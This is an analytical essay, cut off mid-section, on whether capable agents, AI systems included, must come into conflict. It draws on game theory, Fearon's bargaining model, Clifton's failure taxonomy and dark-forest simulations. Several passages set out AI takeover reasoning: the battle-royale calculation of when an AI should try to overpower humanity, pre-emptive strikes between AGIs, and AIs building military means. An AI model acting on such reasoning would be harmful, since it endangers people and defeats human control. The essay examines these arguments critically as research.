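# Does greater intelligence make conflict between agents inevitable? Commitment, deception and the limits of trust

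## The inevitability claim and the ideas needed to test it

Whether greater intelligence makes conflict between agents more or less likely is a question in game theory, the study of war and, more recently, the study of artificial intelligence. An agent here is anything that reliably acts to bring about some outcomes and prevent others, such as a person, state, company or AI system. Its goals are a summary of that behaviour. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, refers to AI systems' preferences in this sense and makes no claim about their inner states.

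The inevitability claim, held by some writers, is that sufficiently capable agents with different goals must end up in conflict because they cannot trust each other. Others hold that such agents would see that fighting is wasteful and would always find a deal. The dispute concerns costly conflict, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. An example is a war that ends with a border both governments could have drawn at the start. A harsh bargain does not count, even if it is unfair.

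### The claim as an argument

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the claim bluntly about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems at least as capable as people across most tasks. A. Nobody argues that trust between AGIs would be unstable because one could always betray the other, so a pre-emptive strike is the most rational strategy. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

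1. Two agents have different goals, and each could use what the other has.
2. Each can model the other's beliefs, aims and likely actions.
3. Each therefore sees that the other could break any promise and fake any friendly signal, and knows that the other sees the same.
4. An agent that can rely on neither promises nor signals is safe only once it has destroyed or subjugated the other.
5. So each tries to strike or subjugate first.

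A. Nobody concedes that most AGIs might find a rigorous way to make agreements, but claims that a single system built to destroy the rest would force all of them to attack. The argument needs to explain why attacking peaceful neighbours would make an agent safer from the violent one, and A. Nobody gives no explanation.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, one participant put more weight on the third premise. If one AI sends another its source code as proof of its goals, the participant argued, the code could be fake, and the more advanced the two agents are, the harder it becomes for either to prove anything. The participant concluded that "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", where going to war means trying to switch the other off, but admitted that this wording was too strong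 and made a partial exception for two copies of the same program.

The argument for inevitability can also start from goals, without considering trust. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time will come into conflict with other AIs, people and states, and so will need the means to defeat them. They argue that this holds for benevolent systems too, because an AI that wants to protect everyone must be able to stop any rival that would harm them.

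The battle-royale argument extends this to many AI systems, each of which maximises one thing without limit. If one turns matter into paperclips and another turns it into pencils, they are mortal enemies, because every atom in a pencil is an atom lost to paperclips. Two versions of the same paperclip program are also enemies if an update has changed the colour of the clips. Each agent gains strength with time, but the number of rivals also grows, so none can wait for long. If the contenders are evenly matched, an agent's chance of final victory is roughly its chance of overpowering humanity divided by the number of contenders left to fight for control.

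Suppose that an agent's chance of overpowering humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles each year. If the number of contenders grows by half each year, waiting improves the agent's chance of final victory. If the number triples, a year's delay cuts that chance from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent, so the agent should attack at once. Agents that improve slowly therefore attack first, and such a world would see many failed attempts. Alliances would do little to prevent conflict, since every ally plans to destroy the others eventually and no outside power would enforce the terms.

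In all these versions, the fourth premise does not follow from the third. An agent that could break a promise would not necessarily gain by doing so, and an attack brings losses and risks of its own. The third premise may not follow from the second either, because an agent that models others well may be good at spotting when they are faking.

### Five abilities that "intelligence" runs together

The argument treats capability as one quantity. At least five abilities matter to it, and they need not grow in step.

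Predicting another agent means representing what it believes, wants and intends (psychologists call this theory of mind) and working out what it will do. Concealment means defeating such prediction by hiding strength or aims, or by sending a friendly signal without friendly intent. If both abilities double, nobody can say in general whether deception becomes easier or harder, but the third premise rests on the assumption that it becomes easier.

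Acting forcefully is the ability to do damage and survive the reply. The attacker in A. Nobody's scenario needs an extraordinary amount of this ability, because it maps every backup of its victim in advance and then completes the attack within seconds. An agent that has excellent insight into its rival but can't carry out such an attack has much less reason to try one. Looking ahead is the ability to trace distant consequences, including the losses from a war and the value of the dealings it would cut off.

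The remaining ability is to bind oneself or be inspected. An agent binds itself by making a promise it cannot later break, and submits to inspection by letting another agent examine how it works to check what it will do. People are bad at both and rely on courts, hostages and reputation instead, but AI systems might do better. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton suggests that they could copy themselves and let their counterparts study the copies. A "more intelligent" agent could be one that is better at this, which counts directly against the third premise, or one that is better at concealment, which supports it.

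### Three small games

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other agents choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a game this way, and its first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners in crime must each decide whether to confess or stay silent. In the version below, which has the same structure, agents A and B can each hold back or attack. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

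| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 4 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Neither agent has made a mistake in this conflict, and better prediction would not prevent it, because A would attack even if it could predict B's choice perfectly. A contract to hold back that neither could break would solve the problem.

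Both agents attacking is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium. Suppose the payoff for attacking an agent that holds back were 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the victim can hit back or the attack destroys part of what it was meant to seize.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
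| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both attack, because each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is at least two in three. If B is equally likely to do either, attacking is worth 2.5 on average and holding back is worth 2. Attacking is therefore the risk-dominant action, which means the one that does better at even odds. Prediction matters a great deal in this game because two agents that could see each other's peaceful intent would have no reason to fight.

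Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest swapped, so mutual aggression is the worst result for both.

| Chicken | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to stand firm if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will stand firm. This gives two equilibria in which one agent stands firm and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one where it stands firm. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random and stands firm one time in three, so they crash one time in nine. An agent that could visibly lock itself into standing firm would win, unless the other had already done the same.

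The inevitability claim assumes that every meeting between capable agents is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a meeting is one depends on the payoffs, which in turn depend on weapons, defences, enforcement and the losses from fighting. In the tables above, changing a single number turns a game in which attack is always best into one in which peace can be self-sustaining.

Nash equilibrium also assumes more than rationality. Each agent's choice must be the best response to what the other *actually* does, so each must somehow hold a correct belief about the other. Suppose two drivers each think the other is 80 per cent likely to yield. Standing firm then has an expected payoff of 4 and yielding 3.6, so both stand firm and crash, even though both reasoned correctly from what they believed. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that advanced AI systems could end up in this position. A rival's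 record comes from other settings, often with lower stakes, and introspection is a poor guide to what a stranger will do because rational agents can differ in how they reason. DiGiovanni quotes Pearce, who made the same objection in 1984, that expectations can fail to match when a player may have several reasonable strategies.

### Why a better deal exists

The games above offer each agent two actions, but real disputes usually allow a third, which is to divide the thing in dispute. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard account of war on that possibility. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why two sides who know beforehand that war would harm them both don't agree on the likely result and keep what the fighting would destroy.

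Suppose a prize is worth 1 to each side, the winner of a war would take all of it, and A would win with probability *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *c*<sub>A</sub> by fighting and B loses *c*<sub>B</sub>, both measured as fractions of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If a peaceful deal gives A a share *x* and B the rest, A prefers the deal to war when *x* is greater than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The shares between those two limits, which both sides prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

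Suppose that A would win with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, which together is 0.2 less than the whole prize. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize is better than war for both. If A were stronger, this range would move up but still exist, so an imbalance of power is not in itself a reason for war.

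The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize to a guaranteed half. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially demanding.

They fit the battle royale surprisingly well. A machine that values each extra paperclip exactly as much as the last one is neutral towards risk, so it would rather have 60 per cent of the available matter for certain than a 60 per cent chance of all of it, less whatever the war destroys. Matter divides easily, and neither the paperclip maximiser nor the pencil maximiser gains anything from the other's losses as such. Unlimited appetite does make the range narrow, because fighting uses up a smaller share of a larger prize. If the prize is a galaxy and fighting would consume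 a thousandth of it on each side, the range in the example still exists but shrinks to the shares between 0.599 and 0.601. The battle-royale argument's remark about enforcement still holds, because the two machines can find a fair split but nothing yet holds them to it.

Fearon makes a similar objection to Kenneth Waltz's older theory that wars occur because no world government exists to prevent them. He argues that if both sides lose something by fighting, whatever the outcome, being free to fight does not explain why they do. An explanation must also show how the lack of an enforcer stops them from reaching a deal that both prefer to war. The inevitability claim needs the same explanation to get from "promises can be broken" to "each must strike".

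A deal within the bargaining range can be a bad one for one of the parties. Suppose B owned the whole prize until A appeared, and now accepts a share of 0.4 because war would leave it with 0.3. B has lost more than half of what it had. Mohseni bases an argument about AI on this distinction between improving on war and being a good deal. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if talks failed, which may be far less than it had before the two met if the other side can harm it. An agreement can be peaceful and efficient and still leave the weaker party wishing the stronger one had never existed. The weaker party can therefore consent to subjugation, which the inevitability claim includes alongside war.

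Taken alone, Fearon's puzzle implies the opposite of the inevitability claim. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter answered the prediction of universal war by arguing that war wastes resources and happens only when the two sides hold different beliefs about its outcome, at least one of them wrong. Sufficiently rational agents, the commenter added, would agree on the probable result and trade resources in that proportion. If they could not agree, they could commit to accepting the result of a mock war over 1 per cent of the universe.

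The prisoner's dilemma counts against the word "only", because its two agents agree about every fact and still fight. Another participant, citing Fearon, argued that secrets are a problem because an agent that may have to fight has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a lack of information bad enough to cause a war might also prevent any agreement on a mock one. The defence was to define "sufficiently rational" so strictly that it included the ability to bind oneself in advance. This makes the conclusion much easier to reach, but it then applies to agents that can already make binding promises, which requires more than intelligence in the ordinary sense.

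### How rational agents might still fight

Clifton's essay classifies the ways the bargain can fail. Clifton counts agents as rational if they maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the action with the best average result given their beliefs and goals. The classification builds on Fearon's and has four main entries.

Private information is something one side knows about its own strength, aims or resolve and the other does not. It can make a risky demand worthwhile. Suppose that A, in the example, knows only that war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and makes one final offer. If A asks for 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise there is a war worth 0.5 to A. A does better on average with the larger demand whenever it thinks the chance of the high cost is above one half. At a chance of 70 per cent, A makes that demand and war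 follows three times in ten. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues, against the optimists, that some side may have had reason to risk a conflict that all sides regret afterwards.

Ignorance alone doesn't fully explain conflict, since B could reveal its cost. Clifton therefore adds that B must be unable or unwilling to disclose it. If B's cost is low, B would gladly prove it, but if it is high, B would like A to think it is low, so A has little reason to believe B's word without proof. Proving its cost may also reveal a weakness of B's.

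A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but it fails because at least one would later gain by breaking it. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. Another is a rising power that cannot credibly promise to stay moderate once it is strong.

The third explanation is that some prizes are indivisible, and Fearon is sceptical of it. Most disputes have many parts, and states can add money or concessions on other matters to make a deal acceptable. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. The dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War allowed no such compromise in practice, but Fearon attributes this to custom and domestic politics. Clifton notes that if two countries draw lots for a holy site, the loser has no reason to give way unless something binds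 it to the result. An indivisible prize therefore often turns back into a commitment problem. The hardest example seems to be a fight over which of two agents will continue to exist, because one agent's survival is difficult to split and the loser of the draw has nothing left to lose by resisting.

Miscoordination is a different kind of problem because it can affect agents that have no secrets and can make perfectly binding commitments. At least one peaceful outcome is available, but the agents fail to settle on the same one. Clifton illustrates this with two overconfident drivers in a game of Chicken. In a more serious form, each side commits to accepting no less than a certain share before it knows the other's commitment, and the shares add up to more than the whole.

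Clifton argues informally that the list is nearly complete. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that agents with no private information can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, provided they can make conditional commitments ("I will cooperate if you have bound yourself to cooperate") and use a shared lottery. So if every equilibrium of their game is wasteful, these agents must lack either the commitments or the lottery. Private information adds one more way for all equilibria to be wasteful. Any remaining conflict occurs because the agents fail to reach a good equilibrium that exists.

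They can miss it in ways that Clifton considers improbable and discusses only in an appendix. One is to settle on the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each attacks because it correctly expects the other to attack. Another is to refuse to cooperate for fear that the other side punishes cooperators in particular. The second does seem far-fetched, but the first deserves more attention than Clifton gives it. In the stag hunt above, an agent must be two-thirds sure that its neighbour won't attack before peace is the sensible choice, and strangers with powerful weapons may have trouble becoming that confident.

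### When fighting is not costly to the fighter

Everything so far assumes that each side would prefer to get the same result without fighting. Some preferences violate this assumption, and Clifton describes two extremes. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to minimise another agent's success. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart for ever than accept any settlement except the one it favours. With such an agent, there may be no outcome that both parties prefer to conflict, in which case the conflict is not costly in the defined sense, however much it destroys.

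Clifton thinks the extremes are unlikely and worries more about weaker forms, which the essay groups together as conflict-prone preferences. These narrow the bargaining range and so make every other cause of war more dangerous. In the running example, if A subtracts B's payoff from its own, it values a loss to B as much as an equal gain for itself. A's minimum share then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which halves the range of acceptable deals. If B feels the same way about A, B's limit falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the range disappears, because each now cares only about the difference between their payoffs, and a war that hurts both equally doesn't change that difference.

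A taste for risk can also eliminate every deal that both sides would accept over war. If A values a share *x* at *x*², half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole to it. War is still worth 0.5 to A, so A needs a guaranteed share of about 0.71 to match it, but B will concede no more than 0.7. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

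Human leaders have gone through a long selection process that tends to remove compulsive gamblers. AI systems go through a different one, and Clifton names two ways it might produce conflict-prone preferences. Training that rewards an agent for outscoring its opponents gives it a reason to give up some of its own points to make them lose more, which is the subtraction in the example above. And a system that learns its goals from human behaviour may copy quarrelsome habits that those people would disown on reflection. Neither has anything to do with how well the system reasons, and greater intelligence would just make a spiteful agent better at acting on its spite.

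### Capability without a guarantee of peace

Clifton's own position, labelled "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", is between the two camps. It holds that extremely capable AI systems may still fight in ways that all of them would have preferred to avoid. The optimists' best argument, which Clifton takes seriously, is that systems that could inspect one another's copies, or jointly build a successor bound to carry out a treaty, would have remedies for secrecy and broken promises that no human government has had.

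Those remedies may come too late or solve only part of the problem. A transparent design may be slow and difficult to build, and an agent that stops to build one may fall behind a rival that does not. In very complex systems, an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many internal details that verifying it would require enormous simulations. A modest improvement in credibility can even make matters worse, because an agent whose threats become slightly more believable may make more of them and then have to carry some out. These remedies also do not solve miscoordination, because agents must sometimes commit themselves before they know what others have done.

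DiGiovanni shares these doubts about the optimists' arguments but still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Clifton's essay gives no overall probability. Its most specific warning is about the order in which the five abilities arrive. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee where their own reasoning about threats will lead. Until then, they would be little better than people at establishing trust.

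## Fear of attack: whether modelling the other side's suspicion leads to a first strike

Two agents that both prefer peace can still go to war if each expects the other to attack. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account in *Leviathan* (1651), which names competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory as the three causes of quarrel. He argued that some people pursue conquest further than their security requires. Where no ruler restrains them, neighbours who would otherwise be content must expand too, because they can't survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes concluded that life without government is a war "of every man against every man".

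The economist Thomas Schelling described the same mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and named it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is afraid and about to shoot first. Later writers call this the Hobbesian trap. The ability to model another mind seems to do harm here, since a householder who could not imagine the burglar's fear would have one less reason to shoot.

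Hobbes advised people to seek peace while they have hope of it and otherwise to use every advantage of war. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) point out in *The Hobbesian Trap* that this describes a stag hunt. Whether fear leads to a first strike therefore depends on how likely each agent thinks an attack is, and on how likely an attack has to be before striking first is safer.

### The dark forest

The best-known modern version of this argument is in *The Dark Forest* (2008), by the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who cannot see one another. Liu takes as axioms that survival is a civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The argument also relies on a "chain of suspicion", in which each side reasons that "it may fear me, and may fear that I fear it". Neither side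 can end this reasoning because neither can verify the other's intentions. The "technological explosion" is the possibility that a weak civilisation overtakes a stronger one before a message can reach it and return. Liu's characters conclude that a civilisation should stay silent and destroy any other that it finds. The argument does not depend on either side being malicious or stupid, which makes it a strong form of the claim that conflict is inevitable.

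In *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou (2026) rebuilds the argument as a game and checks its theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Ou first gives four cases in which both axioms hold and peace can last, so the two axioms alone do not make conflict inevitable.

If civilisations can verify that their neighbours will not strike, attacking only adds danger. If an outside power punishes attackers, waiting can be safer whatever the neighbour does. For a strike that succeeds with probability *q*, the punishment only has to destroy the attacker with probability *q*², or 49 per cent when *q* is 0.7. If defences are so good that strikes always fail, attacking is a waste. If neighbours are close enough to deal with each other often, each can answer an attack with lasting hostility, so patient civilisations gain more by keeping the peace.

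To reach Liu's conclusion, Ou adds five conditions that exclude these cases:

- No outside power can enforce agreements.
- Messages carry no information about intentions, because friendly and hostile civilisations can send the same ones.
- Messages travel so slowly that news is stale and dealings are rare.
- Technology can leap, so a harmless neighbour may become lethal before anyone can check.
- Striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the striker's chance of survival.

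Ou shows that if any one of these is missing, some part of the conclusion can fail. The formal model does not include the axiom about finite resources, although competition for matter may make neighbours more dangerous.

### The strike threshold

Suppose that two civilisations have found each other. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target, *K* the cost of launching one, *M* the loss from extinction and *r* the chance that the other side strikes. A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is *rqM*. A civilisation that strikes pays *K* and is safe if it succeeds. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, the target learns where the strike came from and hits back, again with a chance *q* of success. The attacker's expected loss is therefore (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is better when

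*rqM* > (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*

Dividing both sides by *qM* gives the threshold:

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*)

If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and use almost no resources, a civilisation should strike once it puts its chance of being attacked above 30 per cent. If they succeed 40 per cent of the time, the threshold is 60 per cent.

Even when extinction is at stake, not every risk of attack justifies a strike, because a failed strike also risks extinction. In the formula, a larger *M* therefore makes both striking and waiting worse. As *M* grows, *K* matters less and the threshold falls towards 1 − *q*, but never below it.

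### Why suspicion need not climb to certainty

To estimate *r*, Ou starts with the base threat, *π*, the chance that the other side will strike whatever anyone else does. It combines the chance that the neighbour is hostile now with the chance that it becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. If each is 5 per cent, the base threat is just under 10 per cent. Ou assumes here that every civilisation that becomes able to destroy its neighbour is willing to do so, and acknowledges that this is an interpretation of Liu's idea and does not follow from rapid growth alone.

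Suspicion adds to the base threat, because a peaceful neighbour may attack out of fear. A simple shortcut is to assume that the chance of such an attack equals the current estimate of the danger, *r*. Each round of reasoning then replaces *r* with *π* + (1 − *π*)*r*, where *π* is the base threat. A base threat of 0.1 becomes 0.19, then 0.27, then 0.34, and after twenty rounds it is 0.89. The estimate approaches 1 for any base threat above zero, which would support the claim that conflict is inevitable. Ou's own article relied on this shortcut until a revision in September 2026.

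The shortcut makes the strong assumption that the share of peaceful civilisations that strike equals the estimated danger, so that 5 per cent of them strike when the danger is 5 per cent. This requires their thresholds for striking to be spread evenly from zero to one, which means some would destroy a neighbour even when they estimated almost no danger. Nothing in the axioms or the five conditions implies such a spread.

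If all civilisations are alike, they share the threshold derived above, which is 0.3 when *q* is 0.7. A base threat of 0.1 is below that, so no peaceful civilisation strikes. Each can work this out about the others, so their estimate of the threat stays at 0.1 however many levels of reasoning they add. If the base threat were 0.35, every civilisation would strike, and the estimate would jump to 1 after a single round of reasoning.

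When peaceful civilisations differ in how much danger they tolerate, a few may strike first, or all of them may. Suppose that a fifth of them are jumpy and strike at any danger above 0.05, while the rest have a threshold of 0.3. The jumpy ones raise the danger from 0.1 to 0.28, which is too low for the rest to strike. If a quarter are jumpy, the danger reaches 0.325 and the rest strike too.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads through a population. Each agent has its own cost of attacking, which its neighbour cannot observe. Suppose that attacking a peaceful neighbour brings a gain of 1 and failing to attack an aggressive one brings a loss of 10. Agents with a cost below 1 attack whatever they expect their neighbour to do, and agents with a cost above 10 never attack. The rest prefer peace if they expect their neighbour to be peaceful.

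If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 9, one agent in nine attacks unconditionally. Fear of this group makes agents with costs between 1 and 2 attack too. Fear of the larger group then draws in agents with costs up to 3, then 4, until everyone attacks. If costs run from 0 to 12 instead, one agent in six never attacks. The cost below which agents attack then rises from 1 to 1.75, then 2.31, and eventually settles at 4, so only a third of agents attack.

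This agrees with Ou's corrected result. In the example, fear spreads to everyone because some agents that prefer peace are already close to attacking, others are slightly calmer, and no group is calm enough to stop the spread. Schaefer and Sohn (2022) describe how trust unravels in a similar way when agents are unsure how much others care about their relative standing.

Communication can also stop suspicion from escalating into conflict, even when agents can lie without penalty. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) covers a case where an arms race is certain without communication, then lets each agent say "hawk" or "dove" before acting. Every agent wants the other to hold back, which is a reason to say "dove". But moderately tough agents care most about knowing what the other will do, so that they can match it. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, these agents say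 "hawk", while the most aggressive and the most peaceful both say "dove".

If both agents say "hawk", they hold back, because the message shows that neither is an unconditional attacker. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", they attack each other. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and accept a small risk that the other is lying. Fear would otherwise have spread from aggressive agents to peaceful ones through the moderately tough agents, but these have now identified themselves. If unconditional attackers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Ignoring all messages is also an equilibrium, however, so agents can avoid the arms race this way but won't necessarily do so. This use of messages also contradicts Ou's condition that messages carry no information, so that condition is a stronger assumption than the possibility of lying.

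### Two equilibria and the safer bet

When the chain stops, peace is possible but not assured. The table shows the risk of extinction in Ou's model when the base threat is 0.1 and striking carries almost no penalty.

| What peaceful neighbours do | Chance that the other side strikes | *q* = 0.7, wait | *q* = 0.7, strike | *q* = 0.4, wait | *q* = 0.4, strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 0.10 | 7% | 21% | 4% | 24% |
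| Half strike | 0.55 | 38.5% | 21% | 22% | 24% |
| All strike | 1.00 | 70% | 21% | 40% | 24% |

At both success rates, waiting is the best reply if peaceful neighbours wait, and striking is the best reply if they strike. So restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, and restraint is much better for everyone. The middle row shows which action is risk-dominant, meaning safer for an agent with no idea what a peaceful neighbour will do. That action is striking when *q* is 0.7 and, by a small margin, waiting when *q* is 0.4. If *K* is negligible, striking is risk-dominant when *q* is greater than (1 − *π*)/2, which is 0.45 here.

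The risk from striking is the same in every row because Ou gives the striker the first shot even when the other side is also striking, though both sides can't fire first. Suppose instead that when both strike, a coin toss decides who fires first, and the loser is no better off than if it had waited. At *q* = 0.7, the strike threshold then rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, and the success rate above which striking is risk-dominant rises from 0.45 to about 0.62. Ou's conclusion about the 0.7 case still holds, but a success rate of 0.5 or 0.6 would now favour restraint.

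Small measurement errors can stop agents from settling on the better equilibrium, and risk dominance matters when they do. Suppose each civilisation has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*. One with an estimate above 0.9 strikes whatever it expects its neighbour to do, because its threshold is below the base threat. One with an estimate just under 0.9 would wait if it were sure that its neighbour would too, but the neighbour's estimate may well be over 0.9. So it also strikes, which gives a civilisation with a slightly lower estimate a reason to strike.

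By the same reasoning, waiting is the best choice for very low estimates and then for progressively higher ones, up to 0.45, where attacking takes over. A civilisation whose estimate is exactly 0.45 thinks its neighbour's is equally likely to be higher or lower, which puts it in the middle row of the table. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved the general version of this result in 1993. Ou's proof for the dark forest requires some possible values of *q* at which waiting is always best. It obtains them by letting *q* go below zero, although a real probability cannot be negative.

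This is the most serious way in which reasoning about the other side's reasoning leads to war. At *q* = 0.7, such reasoning eliminates the peaceful equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer peace and the simple form of the chain of suspicion would have stopped. At *q* = 0.4, it eliminates the violent equilibrium instead.

### Offence, defence and the damage from surprise

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Chassang and Padró i Miquel find the same pattern in a model where two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack. They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group gains by attacking a neighbour that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking a neighbour that also attacks, compared with being caught unprepared.

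When both groups know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, only the predatory motive affects whether peace is possible. When their estimates of the benefits of peace differ slightly, the fear of being attacked matters too. For equally armed groups, peace then survives if its long-run value is greater than *F* + *W* − *S*, where *F* is the payoff from a surprise attack, *W* is the payoff when both attack, and *S* is the payoff of a group caught by surprise.

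In the stag hunt described earlier, peace is worth 4, *F* is 3, *W* is 2 and *S* is 0. Peace fails because *F* + *W* − *S* is 5, which is more than 4. If better defences raised the victim's payoff, *S*, from 0 to 1.5, the total would fall to 3.5 and peace would hold, even though nobody's aims or honesty had changed. More accurate estimates would not make peace hold in the original game, because even excellent private estimates do not give the two sides the shared knowledge that peace requires. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that the pre-emptive motive remains at full strength even when the errors become vanishingly small.

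Extra weapons can therefore make war more or less likely. They make war worse for an attacker, which weakens the predatory motive, but they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, which strengthens the motive to pre-empt one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that semi-automatic rifles can destabilise peace for this reason, while large nuclear arsenals preserve it because everyone is ruined whoever fires first.

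Fear of attack can make an agent either more or less aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström's *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) shows that expecting aggression makes an agent more aggressive when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the game resembles Chicken, and an agent that expects aggression backs down. In such games, uncertainty about the other side can keep the peace by deterring an agent that would otherwise attack for gain.

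### Simulated forests

Liu's argument recommends silence as well as attack, but the case for silence is much stronger, so distrust leads to avoidance more easily than to war. If broadcasting makes detection more likely, and detection makes death more likely, then the added risk of death, multiplied by *M*, has to be weighed against the benefits of contact and the burden of hiding. A large *M* decides this choice in favour of silence, because it makes only broadcasting worse. The case for silence holds even if only a few civilisations are hostile and their strikes don't often succeed.

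Ou tested both recommendations in two simulations, with twelve runs of 3,000 steps for each setting. The first has a hundred civilisations, each of which inherits whether it broadcasts its position and whether it strikes any civilisation it finds. Offspring of the survivors replace the dead, and peaceful contacts increase a civilisation's chance of having offspring. With a tenth of civilisations hostile and *q* at 0.7, the share that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to at most 5 per cent in every run. The share with the inherited habit of striking also fell to at most 2 per cent, although striking is risk-dominant at those values when two civilisations have found each other.

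This was because discovery was rarely mutual. A striker mostly killed civilisations that did not know it existed, so it removed few real threats, while failed strikes and witnesses put it in danger. Striking persisted only in a much harsher setting, where 30 per cent of civilisations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 per cent of the time and there were no witnesses. In that setting, strikers made up between 15 and 85 per cent of the non-hostile civilisations in eleven of the twelve runs, and a majority in four. When there were no hostile civilisations and enough to gain from contact, most civilisations kept broadcasting.

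In the second simulation, civilisations grow, occasionally become five times as capable in a single step, and decide what to do by applying Ou's formulas to what they have seen. Silence again prevailed. In the median run, only 10 per cent of established civilisations broadcast. Strikes, however, became common against the weak:

| Size of the civilisation found | Share that non-hostile finders struck |
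|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Overall, a non-hostile civilisation struck 36 per cent of the civilisations it found in the median run, and 37 per cent when no civilisation was hostile. Only 13 per cent of newcomers survived for a hundred steps. When Ou fixed all capabilities at the same level, nobody struck first and 87 per cent of newcomers survived that long.

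Peers left each other alone because a failed strike on an equal risked dangerous retaliation. Striking the weak carried a penalty of only 0.0005 times the loss from extinction. Raising that penalty to 0.05 cut the share of finds that ended in a strike from 36 to 1 per cent. Removing the sudden leaps in technology instead halved the share to 18 per cent, and making strikes visible to others 60 per cent of the time reduced it to 14 per cent.

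These results seem to conflict with Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who find that unequal strength can help peace. In their model, a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one has little to gain by launching it, so neither has a motive to pre-empt the other. But they add that the weaker group must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. Small civilisations in Ou's simulation can't arm themselves this well, and some may soon outgrow the civilisation that found them.

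Ou acknowledges that Lean checks only whether the theorems follow from their assumptions, not whether the assumptions fit any real universe or whether the formal statements match the prose. The main argument has only two civilisations. Both simulations leave out alliances and movement, and Ou chose their settings, including the very low strike cost that the attacks on small civilisations depend on.

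### Deeper modelling put to the test

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated a strong civilisation and a weak one that might overtake it, and varied the depth of reasoning. A level-1 civilisation assumes the other acts at random. A level-2 civilisation assumes the other is a level-1 reasoner with its own beliefs and aims. The penalty for being destroyed is 1. Attacking carries no penalty for a selfish civilisation and a penalty of 0.1 for one with a mild moral objection to destroying others.

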